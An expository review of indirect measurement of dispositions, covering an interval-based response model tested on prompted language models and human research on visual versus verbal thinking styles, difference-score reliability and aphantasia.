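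Researchers who study attitudes and voting encountered this problem much earlier. Lei and Rodriguez (2026) explain in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* that a person can disagree with a statement "from above" or "from below", because their own view lies too far to either side of it. Someone might reject a moderate tax proposal because it taxes too much or because it taxes too little. Formulas that assume a one-way relationship can then give badly wrong results. *pumBayes* (2025), which presents software for analysing votes, warns that they can make extreme legislators look like centrists. The alternatives are called unfolding models, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted the idea to tasks with right and wrong answers.

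### Building the two-sided formula

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use the word "propensity" for a disposition treated as a measurable quantity. In their formula, θ is the subject's position on a scale such as risk-seeking to risk-averse, and the subject is likely to succeed on an item only if θ falls within that item's interval. For the item with the $500 gamble, they draw the interval from −3 to 1, where positive numbers mean risk aversion. A subject can therefore be quite risk-seeking and still be likely to succeed on this item, but can be only slightly risk-averse.

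Call the lower end of the interval l and the upper end u. The subject needs θ to be above l and below u, so the first step is to multiply two logistic curves, one for each requirement:

P = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The first curve rises as θ passes l and the second falls as θ passes u, so their product rises and then falls, but its peak is too low. With an interval from −2 to 2 and a slope of 1, a subject in the middle would succeed only 78% of the time (0.88 × 0.88). With an interval from 0 to 1, the figure would be 39%.

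Their example with coloured pots shows why this is wrong. A subject must choose the pot with more money. The red pot holds $100 in both items, while the blue pot holds $101 in the first and $200 in the second. A slight preference for red is enough to fail the first item, but failing the second takes a strong one. The first item therefore has a narrower interval. But a subject that prefers blue should get both right every time, so a narrow interval shouldn't lower the best possible score.

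Dividing the product by its value in the middle of the interval brings the top of the hill up to 1. This creates a new problem for narrow intervals. For the interval from 0 to 1, the chance of success would be 94% even at the two ends. In the standard formula, b marks the point where success falls to 50%, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wanted l and u to have the same meaning. They therefore make the curves steeper when the interval is narrow. If r is half the width of the interval, the adjusted slope is:

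a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

With a set to 1, the adjusted slope is 1.11 when r is 10, 1.65 when r is 2 and 7.39 when r is 0.5. A wide interval therefore keeps almost its original slope. The complete formula is:

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

For an item with an interval from −2 to 2 and a slope of 1, r is 2 and a′ is 1.65. At θ = 0, both curves equal 0.964, so dividing their product by 0.964² gives a chance of success of exactly 1. At θ = 2, the first curve is almost 1 and the second is 0.5, and the same division gives a chance of 0.54. At θ = 3, the second curve has fallen to 0.16 and the chance is 0.17.

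When a is 1, the value at the ends stays between 0.50 and 0.57 for every width. As u goes to infinity, meaning that the subject can't have too much of the disposition, the formula becomes the standard one. An ability is therefore a disposition with no upper limit.

The slope adjustment was chosen for the shape it produces rather than derived from how subjects behave. It fails when an item's interval is a single point, because 1/r is then infinite, so a tester has to give the interval some width before using the formula.

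### Which side the subject is on

The curve for the interval from −2 to 2 is symmetrical, so a subject at 3 and a subject at −3 both have a 17% chance of success. A wrong answer is therefore equally good evidence for either position. More items with the same interval don't distinguish the two, because both subjects have the same chance of failing each item.

Items whose intervals are not centered on zero can help show which side of zero a subject is on. Suppose a subject gets an item with an interval from −1 to 3 right and an item with an interval from −3 to 1 wrong. A subject at θ = 2 has a 0.90 chance of getting the first item right and a 0.17 chance of getting the second right, so the chance of this result is 0.90 × 0.83, or about 0.74. At θ = −2, the two chances of success are swapped, so the chance of this result is only 0.02. The result is about 41 times as likely from a subject at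 2 as from one at −2.

The method for choosing a final estimate, called maximum likelihood, extends this comparison to every possible value of θ. For the two answers above, the probability of the result is 0.46 at θ = 1, 0.74 at θ = 2 and 0.52 at θ = 3, so the best estimate is about 2. With hundreds of items, a computer adds up the logarithms of the probabilities and searches for the value of θ that makes the total largest:

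log-likelihood = Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

In this sum, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A simpler method picks the point on the scale where the success rate is highest among items whose intervals contain that point. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried both this method and maximum likelihood on a simulated subject with a true θ of −1.5. The simpler method gave −1.09 and maximum likelihood gave −1.51.

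The tester could also tell which side the subject falls on by looking at which wrong option it chose. In the item with the $500 gamble, taking the $10 shows caution and taking the gamble shows recklessness. The formula uses only whether the answer was right, so it could also be used on tasks where the wrong answers have no obvious connection to the disposition.

### Where the intervals come from

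In standard item response theory, testers estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of many subjects. There are far fewer language models than exam candidates, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two equal groups and found the 25 items on one benchmark that discriminated best in the first group. In the second group, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, although this rose to 68% after the researchers added statistical constraints.

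Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have GPT-4.1 read each item and rate its interval, so they don't need many subjects. A rubric describes levels of the disposition from −3 to +3. The model starts at 0 and works outwards, judging at each level whether a subject with that much bias would still choose the unbiased answer more often than not. The interval ends at the last level on each side where the judgment is yes.

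This procedure probably pulls estimates towards zero. A subject with a bias of +2 should pass items whose interval ends at +2 and fail those whose interval ends at +1. But the formula predicts about 50% success for a bias at the end of an interval, so it would place this subject nearer to +1.5.

### Tests on prompted models

To test the method on models with known dispositions, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to induce dispositions in 12 language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and ten open-weight models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They graded the prompts on seven levels, from −3 to +3. On the risk scale, for example, the prompts at +1, +2 and +3 described a mild, a strong and an unconditional preference for certainty.

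The tests covered four dispositions: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company rather than solitude, and answering questions about things one doesn't know (ultracrepidarianism). Each disposition had about 350 three-option multiple-choice items. In one item, a buyer compares a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue car that gets 14.9 and a yellow car that gets 21.2. The yellow car is the right answer, and the rated interval is −2 to +2.

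The estimates mostly rose with the prompted level. Correlations calculated from the published estimates for the seven levels are at least 0.78 in 42 of the 48 combinations of model and disposition. The other six are:

| Model | Disposition | Correlation | Estimate furthest out of line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B | Seeking company | 0.12 | +2.74 when prompted to −3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Seeking company | 0.30 | +3.16 when prompted to −3 |
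| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Avoiding risk | 0.41 | +3.64 when prompted to −2 |
| GPT-4o | Seeking company | 0.60 | +1.44 when prompted to −3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Seeking company | 0.62 | +1.44 when prompted to −3 |
| o1 | Ultracrepidarianism | 0.72 | −13.68 when prompted to −3 |

In the first five cases, the method put a model on the wrong side of the scale. For instance, prompts for extreme introversion produced estimates of extraversion. This likely happened because wrong answers are ambiguous. A very biased subject fails most of the items that could locate it on the scale, and failures alone can fit a θ that is far too high or far too low. GPT-4o and Gemma received the same estimate with the same standard error, 1.96, which covers most of the scale. The standard error for o1's estimate of −13.68 was 393, so the answers hardly limited how low θ could be.

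The artificial ends of the scale may add to this problem. The rater can't give a limit beyond +3, so an interval recorded as −2 to +3 may really have no upper limit. If the fitting program treats +3 as a real limit, it gives a subject at +3 only a 52% chance of success on that item, when the chance should be over 99%. The program could then fit a very introverted model's failures by placing the model above +3.

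A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. For ultracrepidarianism in Llama 3.2, the correlation is 0.95, but the estimates only rise from −1.64 to −0.18. Even when prompted to answer everything with complete confidence, the model scored as slightly cautious. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest it failed to follow the prompts or resisted them. But on the same disposition, no model prompted to +3 scored above 1.67, so the scale itself seems compressed.

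Mild preferences were the hardest to recover. When all 12 models were prompted to mildly prefer blue, six had estimates on the red side of zero, though all six estimates were small, between 0.11 and 0.24. This is discouraging for testers, because an indirect measure would be most useful for detecting subtle preferences.

### Predicting success on other benchmarks

A disposition that appears only in purpose-made items would be of little interest, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether their ratings helped predict success on six benchmarks that other researchers had built for other purposes. These included questions from the SAT and the Law School Admission Test. For each of the 12 models, they trained a program to predict which items the model would get right. One version used 18 ratings of the abilities each item demands, and another also used the items' intervals on the disposition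 scales.

They compared the predictions using a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that the program gave a higher predicted chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. A program that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Adding the intervals raised AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks that the program had not seen in training (p = 0.0068), so it ordered about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. On new items from benchmarks it had already seen, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant. This may be because a program trained on a benchmark can learn the peculiarities of its items from the ability ratings alone, and benefits more from general information when the benchmark is new.

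The researchers also tested whether the program needed the whole interval or only its midpoint. An item that only a perfectly neutral subject would pass and an item that any subject would pass both have a midpoint of 0, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish them. On unseen benchmarks, replacing the interval with its midpoint lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.008, a significant difference for two of the three ways of rounding the midpoint.

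A further experiment used 360 questions about short texts. Half the questions couldn't be answered from the texts, and the right response to those was to say so, which makes ultracrepidarianism directly relevant. The researchers prompted the models to be cautious, neutral or overconfident, but the average gain from adding ratings for ultracrepidarianism was still only 0.016 to 0.019.

The gains are evidence that the ratings carry some information about where a model will fail. They are weaker evidence that a model's estimated θ is correct, because the researchers added only the items' intervals, and the program learned on its own how each model's success varied with them. A rater trying to judge how much risk aversion an item tolerates could also pick up something else that makes the item hard, such as misleading wording.

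### Easy items and unprompted models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that their method could in theory work on any set of tasks, but that factors other than the disposition usually dominate performance on ordinary benchmarks. They therefore wrote easy items so that lack of ability would rarely cause a wrong answer.

Suppose every item has an interval from −2 to 2, and a subject with no bias makes careless mistakes on 20% of them. The formula has no term for carelessness, so it would give a θ of about 1.3 or −1.3 for the 80% success rate. A mixture of shifted intervals would make the error easier to notice, because the mistakes would fall equally on both sides, but researchers would still need to separate mistakes of ability from mistakes of disposition. A response bias could cause a similar error.

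Using easy items has a drawback for anyone who wants an incidental test. The item about the cars openly offers a red one and a blue one, so a subject with a strong preference for red could choose the red car. This is close to measuring a preference by offering a choice, except that one option is objectively better. In a reading-comprehension test about two charities, most questions would have an interval covering the whole scale, because readers could answer them whatever they thought of the charity. Only the few questions whose answers favouritism might change would provide information about θ, and the tester would need some that favouritism makes harder and some that dislike makes harder.

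The second limit is that results from prompted models may not carry over to unprompted dispositions. The prompts act as a positive control, a condition known to change performance, which shows that the test could have detected a change. But they also tell the model how to behave in some detail. The prompt for strong risk aversion instructs it to choose the safer option unless the risky one has a very large advantage, such as an expected value more than 200% of the safe option's. A model that follows this instruction will fail the items that the rubric predicts, because the prompt and the rubric define the levels in similar ways. An unprompted disposition may be less consistent. For example, a model might avoid risks with money but take them when writing code, in which case no single θ would describe it well.

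The unprompted results are inconclusive. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report a pseudo-R² for each estimate, which is near 1 when the formula predicts the answers well and near 0 when it adds almost nothing. For risk aversion, 11 of the 12 unprompted models had a value of 0.12 or less. Low values are partly expected, because a model with no bias should pass nearly every item and leave little variation to explain. But GPT-4o and o1 both had an estimate of −1.34, which is clearly risk-seeking, with a standard error of only 0.02 and a pseudo-R² slightly below zero. Both had the same estimate under the neutral prompt. Four identical estimates with such a poor fit look more like a product of the fitting procedure than a shared taste for risk, a problem readers would miss if they looked only at the small standard error.

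Confirming an unprompted estimate would require evidence from outside the test. For example, a model estimated to be more risk-averse than another should also avoid risks more often in tasks that neither the rubric's writers nor the prompts defined.

### The October 2026 battery

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extend the method from four dispositions to 28. These include the five main personality traits, altruism, the need for power and ten basic values such as tradition and security. They provide a rubric and a set of items for each disposition, with 8,376 items in total. GPT-4o wrote the items, and GPT-5.1 rated their intervals without seeing GPT-4o's target intervals.

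The ratings matched the intended intervals exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The match was exact for 59.7% of items meant to run from −2 to +3, but for only 7.7% of those meant to run from 0 to +3. The rater therefore disagreed most often on the items that should detect a slight bias, and slight biases were already hard to recover in the earlier experiments.

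The rubrics may cause some of the disagreement. Under the cooperativeness rubric, a subject fails an item with an upper limit of +2 once its bias reaches +2, but under the item's intended interval, a subject at +2 still passes. A rater that follows the rubric's wording could easily be off by one level.

The items also differ in structure. Each one tests for bias in only one direction, so every intended interval extends to −3 or +3. This makes wrong answers easier to interpret. If a subject fails an item meant to run from −3 to +2, and the failure comes from the disposition, its bias must be above +2. A tester can combine items for each direction to locate the subject, which is close to using the standard formula twice. For this to work, the fitting program should treat an interval that reaches −3 or +3 as having no limit on that side, as the rubrics mostly do. Otherwise the program could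 again place a strongly biased subject on the wrong side.

The battery makes it practical to test many dispositions on the same scale, but Romero and colleagues did not estimate θ for any AI system. Their agreement figures compare one model's reading of a rubric with items that another model wrote from the same rubric. Romero and colleagues state that there is no ground truth for the correct intervals, and they expect the quality of the rubrics to become clear only as researchers learn how well the estimates predict and explain AI systems' behaviour in different settings.

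## Human experiments on visual and verbal thinking

Psychologists who study thinking styles have no ground truth either, because they cannot directly observe whether a person is thinking in words or images. They have looked instead for tasks on which the two ways of thinking produce different patterns of results. Warford and Kunda gave four such tasks from earlier research to the same 12 adults to compare each person's results across tasks.

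### Four tasks and their second markers

In the digit task, participants repeated back sequences of the longest length they could manage, first without a distraction and then during the maze or the rhyming task. Because they answered aloud, the verbal distraction could not involve speaking. Warford and Kunda therefore printed 40 pairs of letters and had participants mark by hand the pairs that rhyme, such as A and K but not E and R. The second marker is which distraction causes the larger drop in correct sequences.

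In the picture task, which needs no distraction, participants saw pictures of common objects in sequences of five and then recalled them in order. They didn't know that the pictures came from three groups: objects that look alike but have different-sounding names, objects that look different but have similar-sounding names, and objects with neither similarity. People who remember the images should confuse objects that look alike, while people who remember the names should confuse objects whose names sound alike. For example, someone who correctly places nine of ten unrelated pictures, eight of ten look-alikes and five of ten sound-alikes is probably using names. This inference depends on people using the expected names. If someone calls a cat a "kitten", the name no longer rhymes with "hat", so the researchers also checked for unusual labels.

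The arithmetic task measures how people keep track of what to do next. Participants worked through sheets of 30 problems in which the second number was always three and the plus or minus sign was missing. They added on one sheet, subtracted on another and alternated on a third. They did all three sheets alone, then while repeating the word "Monday" about once a second, and then while remembering the angles of two striped patterns (the order of conditions varied between participants). The time needed for each switch is:

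switch time = (time for alternating sheet − 15 × time per addition − 15 × time per subtraction) / 29

The divisor is 29 because a list of 30 problems contains 29 switches. Suppose a woman takes 2 seconds per addition, 2.5 seconds per subtraction and 96.5 seconds for the alternating sheet. The arithmetic accounts for 67.5 seconds, which leaves 29 seconds, or one second per switch. If her switch time rises to 1.6 seconds while she repeats "Monday" but only to 1.1 while she remembers the patterns, she is probably using silent speech to keep track. The researchers calculated the times for adding and subtracting separately in each condition, so a distraction that only slows her arithmetic doesn't increase her switch time.

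The last task is sentence-picture verification, in which a negative sentence should slow down only someone who holds it in mind as words. Warford and Kunda took their scoring from a much larger experiment, which shows more clearly than the other three tasks how much evidence a second marker needs.

### Checking a sentence against a picture

MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, tested 70 university students. Each student read a sentence such as "STAR IS NOT ABOVE PLUS" for as long as they liked, then pressed a key. Half a second later, a picture appeared and the student judged whether the sentence was true of it. A computer recorded the reading and judging times separately.

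A model by Carpenter and Just predicts the judging times of people who use words. It assumes that they store the sentence and the picture as two statements and compare them part by part, starting again after each mismatch. When the picture shows a star above a plus, the model predicts the following numbers of extra comparisons:

| Sentence | Correct answer | Extra comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Star is above plus | True | 0 |
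| Plus is above star | False | 1 |
| Star is not above plus | False | 4 |
| Plus is not above star | True | 5 |

Someone who has already turned the sentence into an image no longer has to process the word "not", so the time they take to judge the picture should depend only on whether it matches the image.

MacLeod and colleagues correlated each student's four average judging times with the numbers of comparisons predicted by the verbal model. The correlations ranged from 0.998 to −0.877. A clustering method divided the students into three groups, with 43 students fitted well by the model, 16 fitted poorly and 11 in between. In the well-fitted group, each extra comparison added about 0.12 seconds, so the hardest kind of sentence took about 0.6 seconds longer to judge than the easiest. In the poorly fitted group, only whether the sentence was true or false reliably affected judging time.

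A poor fit to a verbal model doesn't show that someone is using images, because careless or erratic answers would also fit poorly. A correlation over four points is also imprecise. If a student's four times varied only by chance, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be about equally likely, and about one such student in six would reach 0.679, the lowest value in the well-fitted group.

The reading times were an independent check because the researchers hadn't used them to form the groups. Anyone who turns the sentence into an image should spend longer reading and less time judging. The poorly fitted students took 2.58 seconds to read and 0.65 to judge, while the others took 1.65 and 1.21. Erratic answering wouldn't make students slower at reading but faster at judging.

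Scores from an earlier aptitude test, available for 39 students in the two groups, also supported the interpretation. In the well-fitted group, students with higher verbal ability judged faster (a correlation of −0.44, with spatial ability held constant), and spatial ability made almost no difference once verbal ability was held constant. In the poorly fitted group, students with higher spatial ability judged faster (−0.64, with verbal ability held constant), and verbal ability made almost no difference.

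### Choosing a method that suits one's abilities

The same scores show that a person's method can depend closely on ability. The students who seemed to use images averaged 60 on the spatial test, compared with 49 for those who used words. The two groups had similar verbal scores, 56 and 53. Almost nobody with a spatial score below 55 used images, while above 55 the two methods were about equally common.

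Students below 55 may use words only because images work badly for them. Students above 55 seem able to use either, so their choice is better evidence of a preference. Testers who use this task to measure dispositions should also measure spatial ability and compare people with similar scores.

The method people use also depends on how the task is set up. Tversky (1975), in *Pictorial Encoding of Sentences in Sentence-Picture Comparison*, found that people store the sentence as words when the picture appears beside it and as an image when the picture comes later. *Individual differences and task format in sentence verification* (1988) tested people with different combinations of verbal and spatial ability at several intervals between sentence and picture, and found that both the format and spatial ability influenced the method. MacLeod and colleagues suggest that people are freest to choose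 their method when they can read at their own pace.

The students' response times were very consistent within one session, with reliabilities of 0.97 to 0.99 between odd and even trials. This doesn't show that they would use the same method a month later.

Some evidence links the method to behaviour outside the task. Pezdek, Simon and colleagues found that adults who understood television programmes well were more likely to use images when checking sentences against pictures. But these adults also had higher visual and spatial ability, so the result may reflect ability rather than habit.

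### The results of the 12 participants

Warford and Kunda had too few participants to form clusters, so they used the boundaries from the 1978 experiment. Digit recall and switching between adding and subtracting seemed to rely more on words. Results were mixed for picture recall, sentence-picture verification and subtraction on its own. The Verbalizer-Visualizer Questionnaire was the only measure on which most participants leaned towards visual thinking.

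Only two of the 12 participants were consistent across the four tasks, and both were consistently verbal. If a coin toss had decided each label, one person in eight would have received the same label all four times, or 1.5 of the 12 on average. The two consistent participants are therefore no evidence of a general thinking style. It also isn't surprising that both were verbal, since the group as a whole leaned verbal on two of the tasks.

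The experiment is also poor evidence against general styles. It was a pilot, and the researchers judged the overall patterns from graphs, without statistical tests. Some participants did better with a distraction than without one, which Warford and Kunda attribute to practice, random variation or a change of method. With results this uncertain, even people with strong styles could easily appear inconsistent.

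In *Visual vs. Verbal Processing*, Deryalar (2022) ran four experiments in which people memorised pictures and text, in most cases with a distraction before the memory test. Deryalar found no strong and consistent links between their memory and existing measures of visual and verbal skills and styles. There were some correlations with how efficiently people dealt with the distractions, which suggests that dual-task experiments partly measure skill at the second task.

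### What dual-task losses measure

Suppose Nora recalls nine out of ten digit sequences with no distraction, eight during the maze and five during the rhyming task. Omar also recalls nine with no distraction, but five during the maze and two during the rhyming task.

| | Visual loss | Verbal loss | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Omar | 4 | 7 | 3 | 11 |

Both lose three more sequences to the verbal distraction than to the visual one, so by this measure they lean equally towards verbal thinking. Omar's total loss is more than twice as large, probably because he is worse at doing two things at once. Warford and Kunda plot the two losses against each other. Distance from the diagonal shows the lean, and position along the diagonal shows the total loss.

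Nora and Omar get the same score if the tester subtracts, since each recalls three fewer sequences during the rhyming task than during the maze. If the tester uses a ratio instead, Omar leans more strongly towards words, because he recalls only 40% as many sequences during the rhyming task (two compared with five), while Nora recalls 63% as many (five compared with eight). The tester has to choose the calculation before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the answer they expect.

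Ten sequences per condition are also too few to say much about one person. Suppose someone with no lean has a 65% chance of recalling each sequence under either distraction. Their two scores would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance. Forty sequences per condition would halve the random variation in the percentages but also give people more time to change their method.

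Even a precisely measured difference could reflect flexibility instead of preference, because people can switch methods under strain. Suppose a third person, Priya, normally holds digits as words, as Nora does, but switches to images when the rhyming task starts and loses only one sequence. The marker would then classify only Nora as verbal.

Warford and Kunda expect practice to affect tasks that measure inflexibility more than tasks that measure preference. A tester could look for switching by comparing the first sequences in each condition with later ones. If Priya loses two of her first three sequences during the rhyming and none of the last seven, she has probably changed her method. Her early results would then be better evidence of her habit, but there would be very few of them. Picture recall puts people under less strain, although Warford and Kunda point out that people who notice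 their mistakes may change their method on that task too.

### A visual style and moral judgement

One of the best-known uses of relative accuracy as a measure of style comes from research on moral dilemmas. *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (Amit and Greene, 2012; republished in Spanish in 2015 as *Como ves, los fines no justifican los medios*) tested whether visual imagery makes people less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Amit and Greene reasoned that images provoke more emotion than words do, and that an image of the event is more likely to include the harmful act than the resulting benefit.

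In Amit and Greene's first experiment, 51 participants took two matched memory tests. On a visual trial, they saw a shape, such as a triangle with red stripes, and then chose which of two other shapes was more like it. On a verbal trial, they did the same with words, such as "red", "stripe" and "triangle". The better match shared two features with the original, and the other shared only one. Amit and Greene scored each person's thinking style by subtracting verbal accuracy from visual accuracy. The participants then rated how acceptable it would be, in each of seven dilemmas, to kill one person to save others.

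People with higher visual scores found the killing less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.37. The correlation stayed between −0.33 and −0.37 when the researchers controlled separately for education, political views and belief in God. With about 50 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.59 to −0.11, so the link could be strong or quite weak.

A second experiment, with 40 participants in the main analysis, tested whether imagery has a causal effect. People considered dilemmas while watching a stream of shapes or shape names and reporting whether each item matched the one two steps earlier. In a third condition, they just waited. The computer randomly assigned dilemmas to conditions. Only the visual task made people more willing to accept the killing. After a logarithmic transformation, the average acceptability ratings were 0.55 with visual interference, 0.47 with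 verbal interference and 0.46 with none.

This is good evidence that the effect isn't just distraction. Participants were about equally accurate on the two interfering tasks, which addresses the usual worry that one task is harder than the other. Amit and Greene also cite earlier studies in which some kinds of mental load made people less willing to accept such killings, so one might expect distraction alone to have the opposite effect. But verbal interference made no difference, so the experiment doesn't support their other hypothesis, that verbal processing favours saving the larger number.

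In their third experiment, participants recruited online read one of two dilemmas. In the first, they could save five people by pushing a man into the path of a runaway train. In the second, one person would die as a side effect of saving five. People who read the first dilemma reported picturing the man more vividly than the five. On a scale where 4 meant equally vivid, their average was 2.8, compared with 3.8 for the second dilemma. This difference explained part of the gap in moral judgements, although the measure relies on people's reports of their own images.

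### Style or ability

The interference experiment supports a causal role for imagery, but it doesn't support the claim that the memory score measures a thinking style. Amit and Greene acknowledge that they assessed style indirectly, by comparing visual ability with verbal ability. Their score also doesn't show which method people used on either kind of trial.

Suppose one participant silently names each shape in words, such as "red striped triangle", while another pictures every set of words, and both get 90% right on both tests. Their styles are opposite, but both receive a score of zero. A third participant, who reads badly, gets 90% of the shapes and 75% of the words right, and so receives a clearly visual score whichever style they prefer. The researchers excluded one participant with dyslexia, but a milder reading difficulty could have the same effect on the score.

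The moral judgements are ambiguous too, because all seven dilemmas set saving lives against an aversion to harm. Separating the two by process dissociation would also require dilemmas in which they agree.

A better test would combine the two experiments by giving the same people the memory tests and the interference. If the score reflects a habit of picturing events, visual interference should change high scorers' judgements more than low scorers'. If it reflects only skill with shapes, we have less reason to expect this difference. The two experiments used separate groups, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

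There appears to be no published direct replication. The most relevant recent study, *The perspective-simulating mind*, asked people about their mental images while they considered similar dilemmas. In the dilemma about pushing a man, those who pictured the scene as an outside observer found the act more acceptable than those who pictured it through their own eyes. The vividness of people's images did not differ robustly between the dilemmas. These results suggest that an image's content may matter more than its vividness, but the study didn't measure thinking style by comparing accuracy, so it doesn't test the original correlation.

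### The reliability of a difference score

Even if relative accuracy did measure style, the score could be too noisy to classify individuals. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people, rather than random error. Subtracting one score from another often lowers reliability, because it removes what the tests have in common and keeps the errors of both. If scores on the two tests vary equally and their errors are independent, the reliability of the difference is:

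r(difference) = [(r₁ + r₂)/2 − r₁₂] / (1 − r₁₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. If both tests have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the difference between their scores is (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.50.

This number follows from the variances. If each test has a variance of 1, of which 0.20 is error, and the tests correlate at 0.60, the difference between them has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.60, or 0.80. The error variances add up to 0.40, so half of the variation in the difference is random.

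If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference this unreliable puts about a quarter of people on the wrong side of the average, and about a third of people would switch sides between two rounds of testing. For a single test with a reliability of 0.80, these figures would be about 15% and 20%.

A correlation of 0.60 between visual and verbal tests is realistic. In the sentence-picture experiment, students' verbal and spatial scores correlated at 0.59. *Verbal and visual cognition* (Alfred and Kraemer, 2017) reviews research in which the two abilities share 40–70% of their variance, which implies correlations of about 0.63 to 0.84. If the correlation in the example rises to 0.70, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.33.

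Other pairs of tests overlap much less. Alfred and Kraemer also describe an experiment by Shah and Miyake in which a test of spatial working memory correlated at only 0.23 with a test of memory during reading. If both tests again had a reliability of 0.80, the difference between their scores would have a reliability of 0.74.

Matching the tests, as Amit and Greene did, therefore has a drawback. Using tests with the same format and difficulty makes the difference less likely to reflect something irrelevant, such as one test's longer instructions, but such tests also tend to correlate more strongly, which leaves less real variation in the difference. Longer tests would help by making each score more reliable. With reliabilities of 0.90 and the same correlation of 0.60, the difference would have a reliability of 0.75.

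Amit and Greene do not report the reliability of their style score. Low reliability alone wouldn't explain their result, because random error usually weakens a correlation. If the reliability were 0.50, for example, a true correlation of −0.52 would appear as about −0.37. Low reliability is a more serious problem when the score is used to classify a particular person as a visual thinker.

Nora and Omar's dual-task scores are also differences. People who are good at doing two things at once lose little to either distraction, so the two scores rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other leaves a small signal and the measurement errors of both. *The Sentence-Verification Paradigm* (Hunt and MacLeod, 1978) uses the sentence-picture task to illustrate this sort of conflict between theoretically meaningful scores and reliable ones.

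### Ratios of response times

Riding's Cognitive Styles Analysis compares speed instead of accuracy because it is meant to measure a disposition rather than an ability. In *Cognitive style, working memory and learning behaviour and attainment in school subjects*, Riding, Grimley and colleagues (2003) define style as a person's habitual way of representing information, and say that people who normally use words can form images if they choose to.

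The test assumes that people who think in images respond quickly to statements about appearance because they can read the answer from a mental picture. It also assumes that people who think in words respond quickly to statements about categories because categories are abstract. The computer calculates a ratio of the response times. People with high ratios are classed as imagers, those with low ratios as verbalisers, and those in between as bimodal.

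Dividing one time by the other should remove differences in general speed. A person who takes 1.8 seconds on category statements and 1.5 on appearance statements has a ratio of 1.2, and so does someone who takes twice as long on both. Riding and colleagues say that the method controls for reading speed because everyone reads both kinds of statement.

This works only if slow reading multiplies both times by the same factor. If it adds the same delay to each, the ratio shrinks. Adding one second to both times above gives 2.8 and 2.5 seconds, and the ratio falls to 1.12. A slow reader would then look less like an imager than a fast reader with the same habits. Subtracting one time from the other would solve this problem, but would exaggerate the score of someone who is slower by a constant factor.

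A ratio can be unreliable for the same reason as a difference, since the logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms. Suppose the logarithms of people's times on the two kinds of statement each have a reliability of 0.95 and correlate at 0.90, because fast people are fast at both. The logarithm of the ratio then has a reliability of only 0.50. Very consistent response times therefore don't guarantee a consistent style score, so the tester needs to give people the whole test twice and compare the ratios.

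Riding and colleagues report links between the ratio and learning. In their study of 206 pupils aged 13, working-memory capacity made a marked difference to verbalisers' learning behaviour, as rated by their tutors, but not to imagers'. They also cite studies in which imagers remembered highly visual text better and learned more from pictures. These links suggest that the ratio contains some real information about people, but they don't show that it measures a habit of using images. A person might also answer quickly about appearance because they have paid more attention to how things look or learned more about it. Mayer and Massa also found almost no correlation between the ratio and people's reports of their own thinking.

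### Aphantasia

People with aphantasia cannot voluntarily form mental images, but they can still do many tasks that seem to need them. In *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*, Morales quotes Blake Ross, a co-founder of Firefox, who described learning that other people can visualise things as close to a revelation. Evidently nothing in his ordinary performance had made the difference obvious to him.

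Morales uses mental rotation as his example. In a typical test, a person sees two drawings of an object at different angles and decides whether they show the same shape. The person can imagine the object turning or check its parts, noting perhaps that the long arm ends in two blocks and the short arm points left. Both methods can give the right answer.

Response times might show which method someone used. Someone who mentally turns an image at a steady speed should take longer to rotate it 120 degrees than 60, while someone who checks parts might take about the same time for both. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because keeping track of left and right could also get harder as the angle increases.

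People who perform equally well on a task may be using different methods, or the same method with different awareness of it. Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025), in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, asked people with and without aphantasia whether pairs of words named an object and one of its parts. Both groups showed similar evidence of mentally simulating the objects and of using associations between the words. They conclude that visual imagery and mental simulation are at least partly separate. On this account, someone could simulate an object's features without experiencing a mental image of it, so a marker of simulation would not show who has images.

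Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, describes a study in which people with aphantasia had patterns of activity in the early visual cortex when they tried to imagine something. The activity differed in important ways from that of people who do form images, so it doesn't prove that people with aphantasia have ordinary images and fail to notice them. But it is evidence against the idea that they rely on words alone.

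Most studies identify aphantasia by self-report, usually with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to imagine scenes such as a rising sun and rate how clear the images are. Suggate, Milton and Tree (2026), in *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*, note that there are very few behavioural tests of imagery. Purkart, Delem and colleagues, in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, add that self-reports leave open whether images can exist without reaching consciousness. They developed a priming task that estimates whether people form images without asking them to, so the task is fully incidental.

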